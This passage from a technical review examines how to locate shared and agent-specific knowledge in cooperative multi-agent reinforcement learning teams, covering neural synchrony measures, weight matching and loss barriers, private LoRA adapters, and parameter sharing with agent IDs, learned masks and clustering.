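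The researchers also report that the shared dynamics reflect each individual's representation of the other's distinct actions, not just coordinated behaviour. This makes it less likely that the coupling arises only because both individuals are doing the same thing. Common input could still explain the coupling, because if both agents can see one agent's movements, both may encode them.

### The follow-up on cooperation

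A later UCLA study focused on information about the partner. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes pairs of mice that earned a reward by poking their noses into ports at nearly the same time, eventually within 0.75 seconds of each other. The mice learned to approach the partner's side of the chamber and to wait for the partner before poking. Mice that cooperated better had stronger neural representations of their partner's information. When the researchers inhibited the anterior cingulate cortex, the region they had recorded, cooperation fell substantially.

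Agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning on a similar task also learned to wait. Information about the partner became more important in their networks as coordination improved, and disrupting cooperation-related units sharply reduced performance. These results are more directly relevant to locating knowledge than the shared subspace is, because they concern what one agent encodes about another and whether it needs that information. Common input is also less of a problem, because the claim is that an agent uses information about its partner, which it can get by seeing the partner.

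Disruption can still reduce performance through general damage, such as impairing an agent's ability to move. The dissertation *Learning to work with others*, also from UCLA, reports a more specific test in recurrent agents trained on the same nose-poke task. Silencing units associated with waiting had a different effect from silencing units associated with starting to move. General damage would be unlikely to produce two distinct patterns of behaviour, so the result supports the idea that the two groups had different functions.

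The dissertation also describes agents with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the visual input to process. One head came to focus on the partner and the other on the environment, without instructions to do so. These agents handled new social situations better than agents with one head. This division could make it easier to find what an agent encodes about its partner, although an agent may attend to its partner without using that information.

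### Synchrony between language models

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured coupling between models in conversations such as haggling over a television. They used 21 pairings of six Mistral and Llama models, including models paired with themselves. Each model played a character with a private goal. Before each reply, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

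Their score uses ridge regression to predict one model's activations from the activations that its partner had just before, for every combination of layers:

Sync(A→B) = average over A's layers of max(0, best R² for any layer of B)

They average this with the score from B to A. Each regression used 6,500 samples, and no conversation appeared in both the training and test sets. The paper gives exact scores of 0.46, 0.55 and 0.75 for three pairings.

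Pairs with higher synchrony also achieved better social outcomes, as rated by another language model. The correlations were 0.88 for Mistral pairs, 0.99 for Llama pairs and 0.89 for mixed pairs. Better models might score higher on both measures, so the researchers adjusted for the models' ability to follow instructions. The correlation then fell to 0.27 for Llama pairs and to 0.81 and 0.71 for the other two groups. Zhang and colleagues describe the adjusted correlations as significant, but a correlation of 0.27 cannot be significant with only six pairs drawn from three models. The researchers acknowledge that all this evidence is correlational.

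They used two controls to separate synchrony from the effects of shared context. Synchrony fell when one model received the same background and conversation but no instruction to reply. It collapsed when they paired each model's activations with its partner's from a later turn.

Neither control rules out common input. Activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the model and the prompt, so a copy of the model given the same prompt would have identical activations even if its reply were never sent. The passive model's lower score must therefore come from the change in its prompt, not from its absence from the conversation. The later-turn control shows that fixed backgrounds cannot explain all the synchrony. But common input would also make synchrony decline at later turns, because both models have read nearly the same transcript at neighbouring turns, while at later turns the partner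 has read messages that the first model has not.

A stronger test could use a third model that receives exactly the prompts model A received, including the instruction to reply, but whose replies are discarded. If its activations predicted model B's as accurately as model A's did, the synchrony would not depend on which model was taking part.

In a further experiment, two of the models stated their current emotion at each turn, and the researchers hid these statements from the partner. The researchers could decode a model's emotions from its partner's activations better than a baseline that always gave the average answer. Their predictions of the models' future types of action, such as making a request or a commitment, were only slightly better than the baseline. The messages themselves may have revealed the emotions, so this experiment also needed a comparison with a probe on the raw input,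 in this case the text.

### Testing for common input in a trained team

In a network without memory, the current observation determines every activation, apart from any randomness inside the network. Controlling for the agents' observations would therefore remove all coupling between them, however closely they worked together. It is more useful to measure how much coupling the agents show beyond what they would show if they witnessed the same events without responding to each other.

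A simulator makes it possible to separate the effect of teammates' interaction from the effect of their common setting. The researcher runs two copies of a kitchen with the same layout, starting state and external events, such as orders arriving at fixed times. One real team works in each copy, with its actions sampled separately. The onion cook in the first kitchen and the dish cook in the second cannot affect each other, so coupling between them comes from the common setting. Coupling between the two cooks in one kitchen also includes the effect of their interaction, so subtracting the cross-kitchen score from the same-kitchen score estimates that effect.

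Part of the difference may still come from both cooks seeing the same local events, such as an onion that one of them just dropped into the pot. To check this, the researcher can replay the onion cook's recorded observations to an onion cook from another team. If the stand-in's activity is just as strongly coupled to the dish cook's, the coupling reflects what the role requires an agent to see and encode, and is little evidence of what these two teammates learned together. If the real onion cook's coupling is stronger, joint training may have given the pair a common way of encoding their work, and probes can help identify which variables it involves.

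## Comparing the agents' weights directly

Comparing two agents' weights requires no probe set, recorded episodes or list of variables. The result is easy to misread, though, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. If two agents were trained from separate random initializations, a large distance between their weights is almost no evidence that they learned different things.

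### Different weights, same function

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first unit has input weights (1, 0), the second has (0, 2), and the output weights are (3, 1), so the network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁) + 1 · ReLU(2x₂)

Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only reverses the order of the terms in this sum, so every output stays the same. But the list of weights changes from (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 1) to (0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3).

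We can also rescale units in a ReLU network. Multiplying the first unit's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 doesn't change the output, because ReLU(10x) = 10 · ReLU(x). The table compares both altered copies with the original. Its last two columns give the outputs of a network whose weights are the average of the original's and the copy's.

| Copy | Distance from the original | Cosine similarity | Average network at (1, 0) | Average network at (0, 1) |
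| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Units swapped | 4.24 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
| First unit rescaled | 9.40 | 0.40 | 9.08 | 2 |

All three copies compute the same function, yet averaging the original with either altered copy produces a network that computes something else.

A policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 10¹⁷⁸ equivalent orderings of its hidden units. Tanh units can't be rescaled the way ReLU units can, but flipping the signs of all a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Adding the same amount to the scores of all six of a cook's actions also leaves its policy's action probabilities unchanged.

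Some reinforcement learning studies have compared raw weights anyway. *Semantic-Aware Collaborative Deep Reinforcement Learning Over Wireless Cellular Networks* (2021) uses the cosine similarity of agents' policy weights as a heuristic for choosing which agents should learn from each other, but warns that low similarity does not prove that two agents would make bad collaborators. *Fully Distributed Actor-Critic Architecture for Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained 25 agents on variants of one control task. The agents' parameters differed by about 3% on average, relative to the mean, when they used a method called diffusion to combine what they learned, compared with 59% to 116% when each agent specialised in its own variant.

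The small figure is good evidence that the first group converged to nearly the same policy, since networks with almost identical weights usually behave alike. The large figures are much weaker evidence of different policies, because differences in the order or scale of units can also contribute to them.

### Matching the units

The usual remedy is to reorder one network's units to fit the other's before measuring anything. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe how. If P is a matrix that reorders the units of layer ℓ, then

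W′_ℓ = P W_ℓ, b′_ℓ = P b_ℓ, W′_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ

gives a network with the same function. In a simple recurrent layer, the weights that carry memory from one step to the next need reordering on both sides, as P W Pᵀ.

One way to choose P is to run both networks on the same inputs and pair the units whose activations are closest. This is a linear assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and computers can solve it exactly. For agents, however, the result again depends on the choice of probe set. If neither cook ever holds a dish in the probe observations, the units that respond to dishes may be paired arbitrarily.

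The alternative, weight matching, pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-unit example, the dot product between the original and swapped weights is 6 if we keep the order and 15 if we swap the units back, so the method swaps them and the distance falls to 0. With several hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and finding the best combination of orders is computationally intractable. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore solve one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until the orders stop changing. This takes seconds to a few minutes.

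Matching does not undo rescaling. For ReLU networks, a researcher can scale each unit before matching so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias has length 1, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, this turns both the original and the rescaled copy into 3 · ReLU(x₁) + 2 · ReLU(x₂). The researcher should also check that the two agents' inputs mean the same thing, because reordering hidden units cannot correct for observations in different formats.

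### Testing the line between two networks

Distance after matching is still a poor measure of what two networks share. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) found that matching did not greatly reduce the distance between separately trained networks, but it did align the directions that matter most to each layer's function. To detect that kind of agreement, researchers test how well networks perform when their weights lie on the straight line between the two original sets.

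The standard score is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights and L is the loss. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to 0. For the network with swapped units, let the loss be the mean squared difference from the original outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both ends have a loss of 0, but the midpoint has a loss of 2.5, so the barrier is 2.5. Matching the units first reduces it to 0.

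Ainsworth and colleagues tested image classifiers trained from different random starts. Matching removed the barrier on handwritten digits and reduced it by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, matching removed the barrier only when the networks were wider than usual. The researchers found no connectivity early in training. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, although that pair did not come from ordinary training.

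The width result is a concern for MARL, where policy networks are often small. The barrier may not even fall steadily as width increases. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* shows that in a simple two-layer setting it follows a "double descent", so a somewhat wider network can have a higher barrier. For agents built on transformers, reordering alone may not be enough. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained transformers by also allowing rotations and other invertible transformations.

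A low barrier after matching is therefore good evidence that two networks compute their outputs in a similar way. A high barrier is hard to interpret, because the networks may work differently or the search may have missed a better match. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that there are too many orderings to rule out a missed match.

In teams of three or more, matches between pairs of agents may be inconsistent. If agent 1's units are matched to agent 2's, and agent 2's to agent 3's, the combined match between 1 and 3 may differ from the one found directly. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier evidence supports only a weak claim, that a suitable reordering exists for each pair of networks. Git Re-Basin includes a method for several networks that aligns each one with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in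 Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that the average of unaligned networks may perform badly, and merges networks in pairs instead. To compare teammates without merging them, a researcher could align all the agents to one of them, then repeat the analysis with a different reference agent.

### Why teammates are harder to test

The loss barrier assumes that both networks perform about equally well at the same task, but teammates may have different jobs. Suppose we replace the onion cook with a series of blends that gradually approach the dish cook. By the last blend, the team has two dish cooks and may deliver nothing. A fall in return could mean that the blends lost knowledge both cooks share, or only that nobody was fetching onions.

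One solution is to test each blend only on observations where both cooks strongly prefer the same action, and to count how often the blend still prefers it. The two unblended cooks then score 100%, and a drop in the score for blends between them is a barrier for the behaviour they share. Two onion cooks from separately trained teams are easier to compare by return, but they may have learned different conventions, so even an unblended onion cook from one team could do badly with the other team's dish cook.

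Nobody seems to have published a study that matches the hidden units of agents trained as a team and then tests networks along the straight line between their weights. Hu and colleagues consider teammates' parameters, but conclude that comparing them directly does not necessarily reveal how similar the policies are. Evidence on single reinforcement learning agents is also thin. Metternich's master's thesis, *Value-based Reinforcement Learning via Mode Connectivity* (2026), describes the area as largely uncharted. It reports paths between well-performing deep Q-networks, but these paths are curved.

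Metternich also trained a continuous family of networks to play Atari games while pushing their parameters apart. The parameters became diverse, but the networks did not differ much in function. Encouraging teammates to have different weights could likewise produce several versions of one policy.

The results for image classifiers may not carry over to agents, because a classifier's training data stay fixed, whereas an agent's data change as its policy changes and, in a team, as its teammates learn. A good first test would be the navigation task of Bettini and colleagues, in which agents with the same goal independently learned the same behaviour. If matching connected these agents more easily than agents with different goals, the method would have passed a basic check on a trained team.

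### When agents start from the same weights

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line connectivity is common when researchers align the networks, and also when the networks share the early part of their training, so their units already correspond.

Starting from the same random weights is often not enough to keep separately trained networks connected. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained copies of one network on the same data in different random orders. Copies that started from the same random weights ended in different minima, except for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Copies that started from the same pretrained weights stayed connected. An intermediate procedure, which *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise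 Connectivity* (2025) calls "model spawning", is to train one network for a few epochs, copy it, and then train the copies separately.

Pretraining also seems to help with control policies. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports that networks fine-tuned on different rewards from one pretrained start remained linearly connected, including in locomotion tasks. *Merging Decision Transformers* (Lawson and Qureshi, 2023) averaged policies for different simulated bodies and found that a common pretrained start was important. Teammates that began as copies of a partly trained policy are therefore safer to compare than the 15 agents of Hu and colleagues, which shared only their initial parameters. A researcher can check whether the trained agents' units still correspond by running unit matching. If the matching leaves nearly every unit in place, they probably do.

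Even then, the full weights are the wrong thing to compare, because they include everything the agents started with. The better choice is each agent's change from the common start, layer by layer:

Δ_i = W_i − W_0

Let W_0 be the two-unit network above. Agent A raises the first output weight from 3 to 4, and agent B raises the second from 1 to 2. The cosine similarity of their full weights is 0.95, so the agents look nearly identical. The similarity of their changes is 0, because they altered different weights. It is useful to report the similarity of the changes for each layer, along with the size of each change relative to the starting weights, because two tiny changes may have little effect on behaviour even when they are very similar.

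Starting the agents from the same weights fixes the order of the units but does not remove the problem of rescaling. Suppose agent C leaves the output weights alone and raises the first unit's input weight from 1 to 4/3. Agents A and C then compute the same function, 4 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂), even though the similarity between their changes is also 0. A behavioural comparison is therefore needed before low similarity between changes can be called specialisation.

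High similarity also needs a control, because related observations can change agents' weights in similar ways even if the agents don't work together. Comparing agents from different teams that started from the same weights shows how much similarity to expect from the task and the initial weights alone.

If two teams started from different base policies, their weight changes are not directly comparable, because the bases' units do not correspond. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) uses unit matching to transfer such changes from one base to another. The same method could put the two teams' changes in the same unit order.

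Other designs also produce agent parameters that need no matching, such as masks that select parts of a shared network. In *HyperMARL* (2024), one common network generates each agent's policy from that agent's embedding, a learned list of numbers. The embeddings start with an average cosine distance of 1. After four agents had learned to navigate to the same goal, the distance was 0.88. This drop was statistically significant, but the distance was still far from 0 even though the agents had the same goal, so embedding distances can greatly overstate differences in what agents need to do.

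### Comparing private adapters

An adapter makes the common start explicit. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay frozen and training adds a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

W_i = W_0 + A_i B_iᵀ

If W_0 has d rows and k columns, A_i is d × r and B_i is k × r. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. According to *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a low rank restricts the change to its most essential features, while a higher one can capture more complex information. For a 64 × 64 layer, a rank of 8 means training 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096.

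Teams of language models increasingly use this arrangement. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), each agent has a private adapter on one frozen model. Training rewards every agent with the same team return but updates each adapter only on its own agent's decisions. *NeuroMAS* (2026) also gives each agent its own adapter. When its team grows, existing agents keep their trained adapters and new ones start with inactive adapters. A fair comparison of what the agents learned after the expansion must therefore subtract the older adapters' earlier weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) and *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) examine the separate question of whether private adapters perform better than a shared one.

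Comparing A_i with A_j, or B_i with B_j, is a mistake because the factors are not unique. Flipping the sign of every number in both factors leaves their product unchanged, yet the old and new factors have a cosine similarity of −1. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing A with AM and B with B(M⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same product. Researchers should therefore multiply the factors and compare the products. For large models they can get the dot product of two changes without building either one in full:

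⟨A₁B₁ᵀ, A₂B₂ᵀ⟩ = trace((A₁ᵀA₂)(B₂ᵀB₁))

Singular value decomposition of each product gives more detail than a single score. It separates the directions in the layer's input that an adapter responds to from the directions in the output that it changes. For example, two cooks' adapters might both respond to how full the pot is but make different actions more likely.

Random initial values can hide agreement between adapters. Usually one factor starts at zero and the other at random values, so that the adapter has no effect at first. Suppose that A starts at zero and each agent draws its own B from a normal distribution. If two agents receive the same gradient, the expected similarity between their weight changes after one step of ordinary gradient descent is only about r / (r + k + 1), or 0.11 for a rank r of 8 and k = 64 inputs. Further training can move B and weaken this effect, but a low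 similarity between adapters may still reflect their random starts. Giving every agent the same initial B avoids the problem.

### LoRASA

In *Low-Rank Agent-Specific Adaptation (LoRASA) for Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, Zhang, Kapoor and Sun (2025) applied private adapters to conventional MARL. They first trained one policy for all agents, then froze it and gave each agent its own adapters, which they trained on that agent's experience. The adapters covered the policy's weight matrices, including the recurrent ones, but not its biases or normalisation layers.

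The experiments used simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, and battles in the video game StarCraft II, with five random seeds. LoRASA often did better than a shared policy with agent IDs, and it matched or beat separate networks in many tasks with far fewer parameters. The fully shared policy remained ahead on some maps. Adapters did not help when the underlying algorithm could not learn a task at all, as with MAPPO on a humanoid robot.

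In further experiments, adapting only the earliest layers made little difference, adapting later ones helped more, and adapting all layers generally worked best. This suggests that agents can share their early processing of observations but benefit from private processing later. Zhang and colleagues also compared ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 64, where 64 is full rank, and found that 8 often matched or outperformed the higher ranks. They take this as support for the view that differences between agents occupy a small subspace. But a rank-64 adapter can represent everything a rank-8 adapter can, so when it did worse, the cause must be how it trained. The singular values of the trained rank-64 weight changes would be a more direct test, because they would show how many directions the agents used when all were available.

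Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as sparse because fewer entries exceed a given threshold in them than in the shared policy. This shows that the changes are small, but not that they leave most weights untouched, as sparse changes would, because a low-rank product can alter every weight in a layer slightly. The paper's heat maps of the layers look similar across agents at first and diverge later, which is consistent with the experiment on adapting single layers. The maps are captioned as activations, but their dimensions match the weight matrices, so it is unclear what they show.

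The paper also reports distances between the agents' policies. On a map with two marauders, seven marines and a medivac (a flying healer), the distances were 1.5 to 2.2 between units of the same type and 2.2 to 3.9 between marauders and marines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different roles lead to greater distances, but the medivac complicates this. Its distance from one of the marines is 7 in one direction and 0.95 in the other. In the second direction, it is closer to every other unit than any two marines are to each other. A Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the same in both directions, so the most likely explanation is that each direction used a different agent's observations. If so, the measured size of the medivac's specialisation depends on which observations are used to compare the policies.

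LoRASA's division between a frozen policy and per-agent adapters may not match the division between shared and specialised knowledge. The frozen policy receives agent IDs, so it can already contain different behaviour for different agents. Zhang and colleagues also recommend freezing it while it is still improving, so every agent may have to learn the same remaining skills in its own adapter. Averaging the adapters' products over the team gives an estimate of what they have in common, but the estimate needs a baseline. If n agents have unrelated changes of equal size, the squared size of their average is still 1/n of the squared size of each change, or a quarter for the four agents controlling one of the simulated robots.

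## Studying teams that share parameters

Agents that share one network have identical weights, so any differences in their roles must come from their inputs or, in a recurrent network, from the hidden state each agent has built up during the episode. Researchers need to find out which inputs distinguish the agents and which parts of the network each agent relies on.

Most studies of parameter sharing aim to improve learning, so their main evidence is the return. Comparing returns can show that one way of sharing works better than another, but it doesn't show where any knowledge is located.

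### What an agent ID adds to the network

The usual agent ID is one-hot, meaning a list with one entry per agent, all 0 except for a 1 in the agent's own place. In a team of three, agent 2's ID is (0, 1, 0). Let o be the observation, W the first-layer weights on it, e_i the ID of agent i, U the weights on the ID and b the ordinary bias. The first hidden layer then computes

h = ReLU(W·o + U·e_i + b)

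Multiplying U by a one-hot list picks out one of its columns, u_i, so this is the same as

h = ReLU(W·o + b + u_i)

The ID therefore gives each agent a private bias. In a layer with 128 units, this bias has 128 numbers per agent, while a second layer of the same width has 16,384 weights, all of them shared. When the network trains on a teammate's experience, agent i's entry in the ID is 0, so the gradient for u_i is also 0. The column u_i is the only part of the network trained solely on agent i's experience.

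A private bias can change how an agent responds to its input, because it can switch hidden units off. Suppose a pot holds x onions, from 0 to 3, and two hidden units both receive x. One unit raises the score for fetching an onion and the other the score for fetching a dish. If the onion cook's column is (0, −3), its units output x and 0. If the dish cook's column is (−3, 0), its units output 0 and x. With two onions in the pot, the first cook prefers the onion and the second prefers the dish, although they see the same thing and share every other weight. In a network without a hidden layer, an ID could only add a fixed amount to each action's score, so both cooks' scores would respond to x in the same way.

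If two agents have identical columns, they have identical policies. Different columns are weaker evidence of different policies, because columns usually start at different random values and later layers may ignore the units they affect. A more direct test is to run the trained team with the same ID for every agent, once for each ID. If the return does not fall, the team does not need the differences between the columns, and any division of labour comes from the agents' situations. If it falls, the researcher can feed one observation to the network with each ID and see which actions change.

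### A task that one policy cannot solve without an ID

Suppose two agents always receive identical observations, can each go left or right, and earn a reward of 1 only if they choose different actions. If they share one policy without memory, both go left with the same probability p. They sample their actions separately, so the probability of success is

P(success) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

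Suppose two agents must go in different directions, one left and one right. If they share a policy without agent IDs and receive the same observation, each independently goes left with the same probability p. The team then succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½, reached when p is ½. Training for longer or using a larger network cannot raise this limit. With an ID, the policy can send agent 1 left and agent 2 right, so the team always succeeds. The limit is lower for larger teams. If three agents have to choose three different actions, the best shared policy without IDs succeeds 6/27 of the time, or about 22%.

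Memory can also allow agents with the same weights to act differently. If each agent remembers its last action and whether it earned the reward, both can follow the rule "repeat the last action if it worked, otherwise choose at random". Over ten steps they succeed about nine times on average, compared with five at best without memory. The weights contain only the rule. Which agent goes left is random in each episode and is recorded only in the agents' memories, which last until the episode ends. A researcher who reset the memories before comparing these agents would find no difference between them.

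### What the theorem on agent indication proves

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the use of IDs "agent indication" and show that a single policy can reproduce any set of individual policies if no two agents can receive the same observation. Each observation then determines which agent's policy to follow. Adding the agent's ID to every observation ensures this in any task. If the individual policies were optimal, the single policy is too.

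The proof assumes that the shared policy can be any function from observations to action probabilities, with no limit on its size, and does not cover how an algorithm would find it. Terry and colleagues describe the result as allowing "convergence to optimal policies", but they prove only that such a policy exists. They also take each agent's optimal policy as given. In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so these individual policies must work well together. The theorem therefore shows that sharing a network with IDs need not prevent specialisation, but not that a trained network will have specialised.

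When agents' observations or actions differ in size, padding can make them the same size. Terry and colleagues tested padding and several ways of marking images with the agent's type in five games. In Prospector, where two kinds of agent collect and bank gold, the three best configurations all added channels of solid black or white and scored 29 to 40, while the best configuration with any other marking scored 12. In a cooperative game with two identical agents, six of the ten best configurations had no marking, although the best one did. The search also varied learning rates and other settings, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the marking. They also don't show what the network did with it.

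### Removing IDs and unit types

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with and without IDs. All the agents shared one network with two layers of 128 units and learned from a common store of experience, despite the word "Independent" in the title. A team succeeded when every agent reached a single goal on a square grid. The grids were 8 to 32 cells wide, and agents occupied between 3% and 50% of the cells at the start.

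Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 seeds each, and describes three regimes. Teams coordinated reliably in small, sparse grids. Under intermediate conditions, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down, and in large or crowded grids it failed. The boundaries between regimes depend partly on the analysis, which measures how far each condition is from the experiment's own 60th percentiles for success and stability. Episodes also ended once the total reward reached 0.8 per agent. With eight or more agents, this can happen before the last agent arrives, so if the evaluation used the same rule, it could account for some of the failures in crowded grids.

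When Yamaguchi removed the agents' IDs, in tests with 25 seeds on the two smaller grid sizes, success no longer varied with density and the coordinated regime disappeared. This is surprising because the agents all had the same goal and no obvious need for different roles. The result shows that IDs affected learning, but Yamaguchi's explanation is less convincing. He attributes the unstable regime to "kernel drift", the way an agent's environment changes as its teammates learn, and argues that removing IDs eliminates the drift by making the agents symmetrical. But a shared policy still changes with every update, so each agent's environment does too.

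Removing IDs also shrinks the network, especially for larger teams. A team of two loses 256 private weights, while a team of 128 loses 16,384, as many as the second layer has. Giving each agent a random ID in every episode would keep the network the same size while preventing lasting roles. Yamaguchi trained new teams without IDs, which tests whether IDs matter for learning. A researcher would have to change the IDs after training to find out whether a trained team still relies on them.

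Agents that share parameters can also behave differently because their inputs describe their bodies. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trained StarCraft units through one shared policy to reach a goal state, such as having no enemy health left, instead of giving them detailed rewards. One map had two stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three zealots, which fight at close range. After 8 million steps, the units had begun to specialise by type, with stalkers attacking from range while zealots closed in. The researchers saw this by watching the policies at different stages of training.

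Removing the unit types from the observations tests whether the policy uses them to assign these behaviours. Hiding the types from a trained team shows whether its behaviour depends on that input, although the team may also do badly because it has never seen observations without it. Training a new team without the types shows whether units can specialise using other cues, such as health or position, which may reveal a unit's type. If the new team does just as well, the type input was unnecessary, but the original policy may still have relied on it. In both cases, comparing the two types' actions in matched situations would be more informative than comparing win rates, because a lower win rate could come from worse aim or movement as well as from lost specialisation.

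### Grouping agents before they learn

A shared network with agent IDs may be able to represent every role and still fail to learn them. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), using coloured agents that had to move to the landmark of their own colour without seeing any agent's colour. The task is easy with separate networks because each agent always goes to the same landmark. A shared network with IDs did sharply worse once there were three colours.

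To check whether the network was too small, the researchers widened its two layers from 128 units for one colour to 401 for eight, so that the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of colours. The network still failed to learn the task well. They conclude that the agents interfere with one another, with updates that help one agent overwriting what another needs. The experiment makes lack of capacity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure interference directly, which would require testing, for example, how an update on red agents' experience changes the blue agents' actions.

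Their solution, selective parameter sharing (SePS), gives similar agents one network and different agents separate networks. It chooses the groups before the agents learn any policy:

1. All the agents act at random, and the researcher records each observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. An encoder receives only an agent's ID and outputs a distribution over a short code z, with five numbers in these experiments.
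3. A decoder receives z along with the agent's observation and action, and predicts its reward and next observation. Since the observation and action bypass the encoder, z is useful only for what they leave out, such as which colour of landmark earns that agent a reward.
4. Training reduces the prediction errors while keeping the distribution of z close to a fixed Gaussian.
5. The k-means algorithm sorts the agents' average codes into clusters. A standard index of how well separated the clusters are can choose their number.
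6. Each cluster gets its own network, which its members share throughout reinforcement learning.

The table gives the highest evaluation returns for four of the tasks. The landmark scores are negative, so values closer to 0 are better.

| Task | Separate networks | SePS | One network with IDs | One network without IDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks, 30 agents, five colours with different sensors | −398 | −374 | −948 | −1,423 |
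| Warehouse, 16 robots of two types | 0.33 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 1.03 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, ten units of three types | 72 | 179 | 168 | 129 |

Separate networks did well in the landmark task but failed almost completely in the warehouse, where rewards are rare and agents benefit from learning from each other's successes. In StarCraft, the gap between SePS and the network with IDs is smaller than the variation between seeds. These figures compare training methods and don't show where knowledge is stored.

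The clusters are more informative, since they matched the agents' types in every environment and seed, even when the agents could not observe their types. But they describe the rewards and dynamics that agents face while acting at random, before any policy has been learned. Two Overcooked cooks have the same abilities and reward, so SePS would probably put them in one cluster even if one later specialised in onions. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest rerunning the procedure with trained policies. The codes can also reflect incidental differences. In StarCraft, units of the same type had different codes, which the researchers attribute to their starting positions.

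### Subnetworks and learned masks

SePS needs a new network for every type of agent. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) keeps the clusters but gives each one a different part of a single network. A second network, with fixed random weights, turns the centre of each cluster into a number between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit. The cluster uses only the units whose numbers exceed 0.2. For a team of 30 agents in three colours, this needs a third as many parameters as SePS and a thirtieth as many as one network per agent.

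Switching off a unit in the first hidden layer has the same effect as the large negative bias in the ID example, except that the choice of units is fixed before reinforcement learning starts. Overlap between two clusters' subnetworks therefore depends on their codes and the random network, so it cannot show what the policies learned to share. The evidence for the method consists of returns and model sizes.

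*Kaleidoscope* makes the masks part of what the agents learn. Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, give agent i the weights

θ_i = θ_0 ⊙ M_i

where θ_0 is the shared set of weights, M_i is a list of 0s and 1s, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Agent i keeps weight k if its absolute value exceeds a learned threshold:

m_i,k = 1 if |θ_0,k| > σ(s_i,k), and 0 otherwise

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps the threshold between 0 and 1, and s_i,k is a learned number for that agent and weight. Agents that keep the same weight use the same value for it. The method occasionally resets some of the weights that every agent has dropped, so that they become available again.

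Comparing two agents' masks shows which weights both agents use, which only one uses and which neither uses. This comes closer to locating knowledge than comparing returns does. In a game where predators chase prey, every agent ended up with a different mask, and the differences changed during training. The four predators split into two pairs and surrounded the prey, while predators that shared all their weights chased the same prey and ignored another.

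However, training also rewards the agents for having different masks. The method adds a term that grows with the total size of the weights on which each pair of masks disagrees:

J = Σ_{i≠j} ‖θ_0 ⊙ (M_i − M_j)‖₁

Low overlap is therefore partly built in and does not measure how much specialisation the task required. Li and colleagues also trained a version without this term, and performance fell more than when they removed any other component. The masks from that version would better indicate how much the agents separate on their own.

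Measured overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In the environment suite that includes the predator game, masking reduced computation by about 10%. If two agents each dropped a random 10% of their weights, both would use 81% of the weights and at least one would use 99%. They would therefore share 82% of the weights that either used, even if they had not learned to share anything. The formula for the masks also guarantees some overlap, because the thresholds never reach 1 and so all the agents keep every weight whose absolute value is 1 or more.

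Two agents with different masks may still behave alike, for example if the weights they disagree on feed into units that are rarely active. A direct test is to run both agents with only the weights they have in common, θ_0 ⊙ M_1 ⊙ M_2. If both cooks can still load onions, those weights are enough for that skill. If one of them can't, the removed weights may have contained the skill, or the network may have failed because it lost too many connections. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, of similar size and from the same layers, would help separate these explanations. Swapping the cooks' masks would then show whether they also swap jobs.

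### Policies with a common and an individual part

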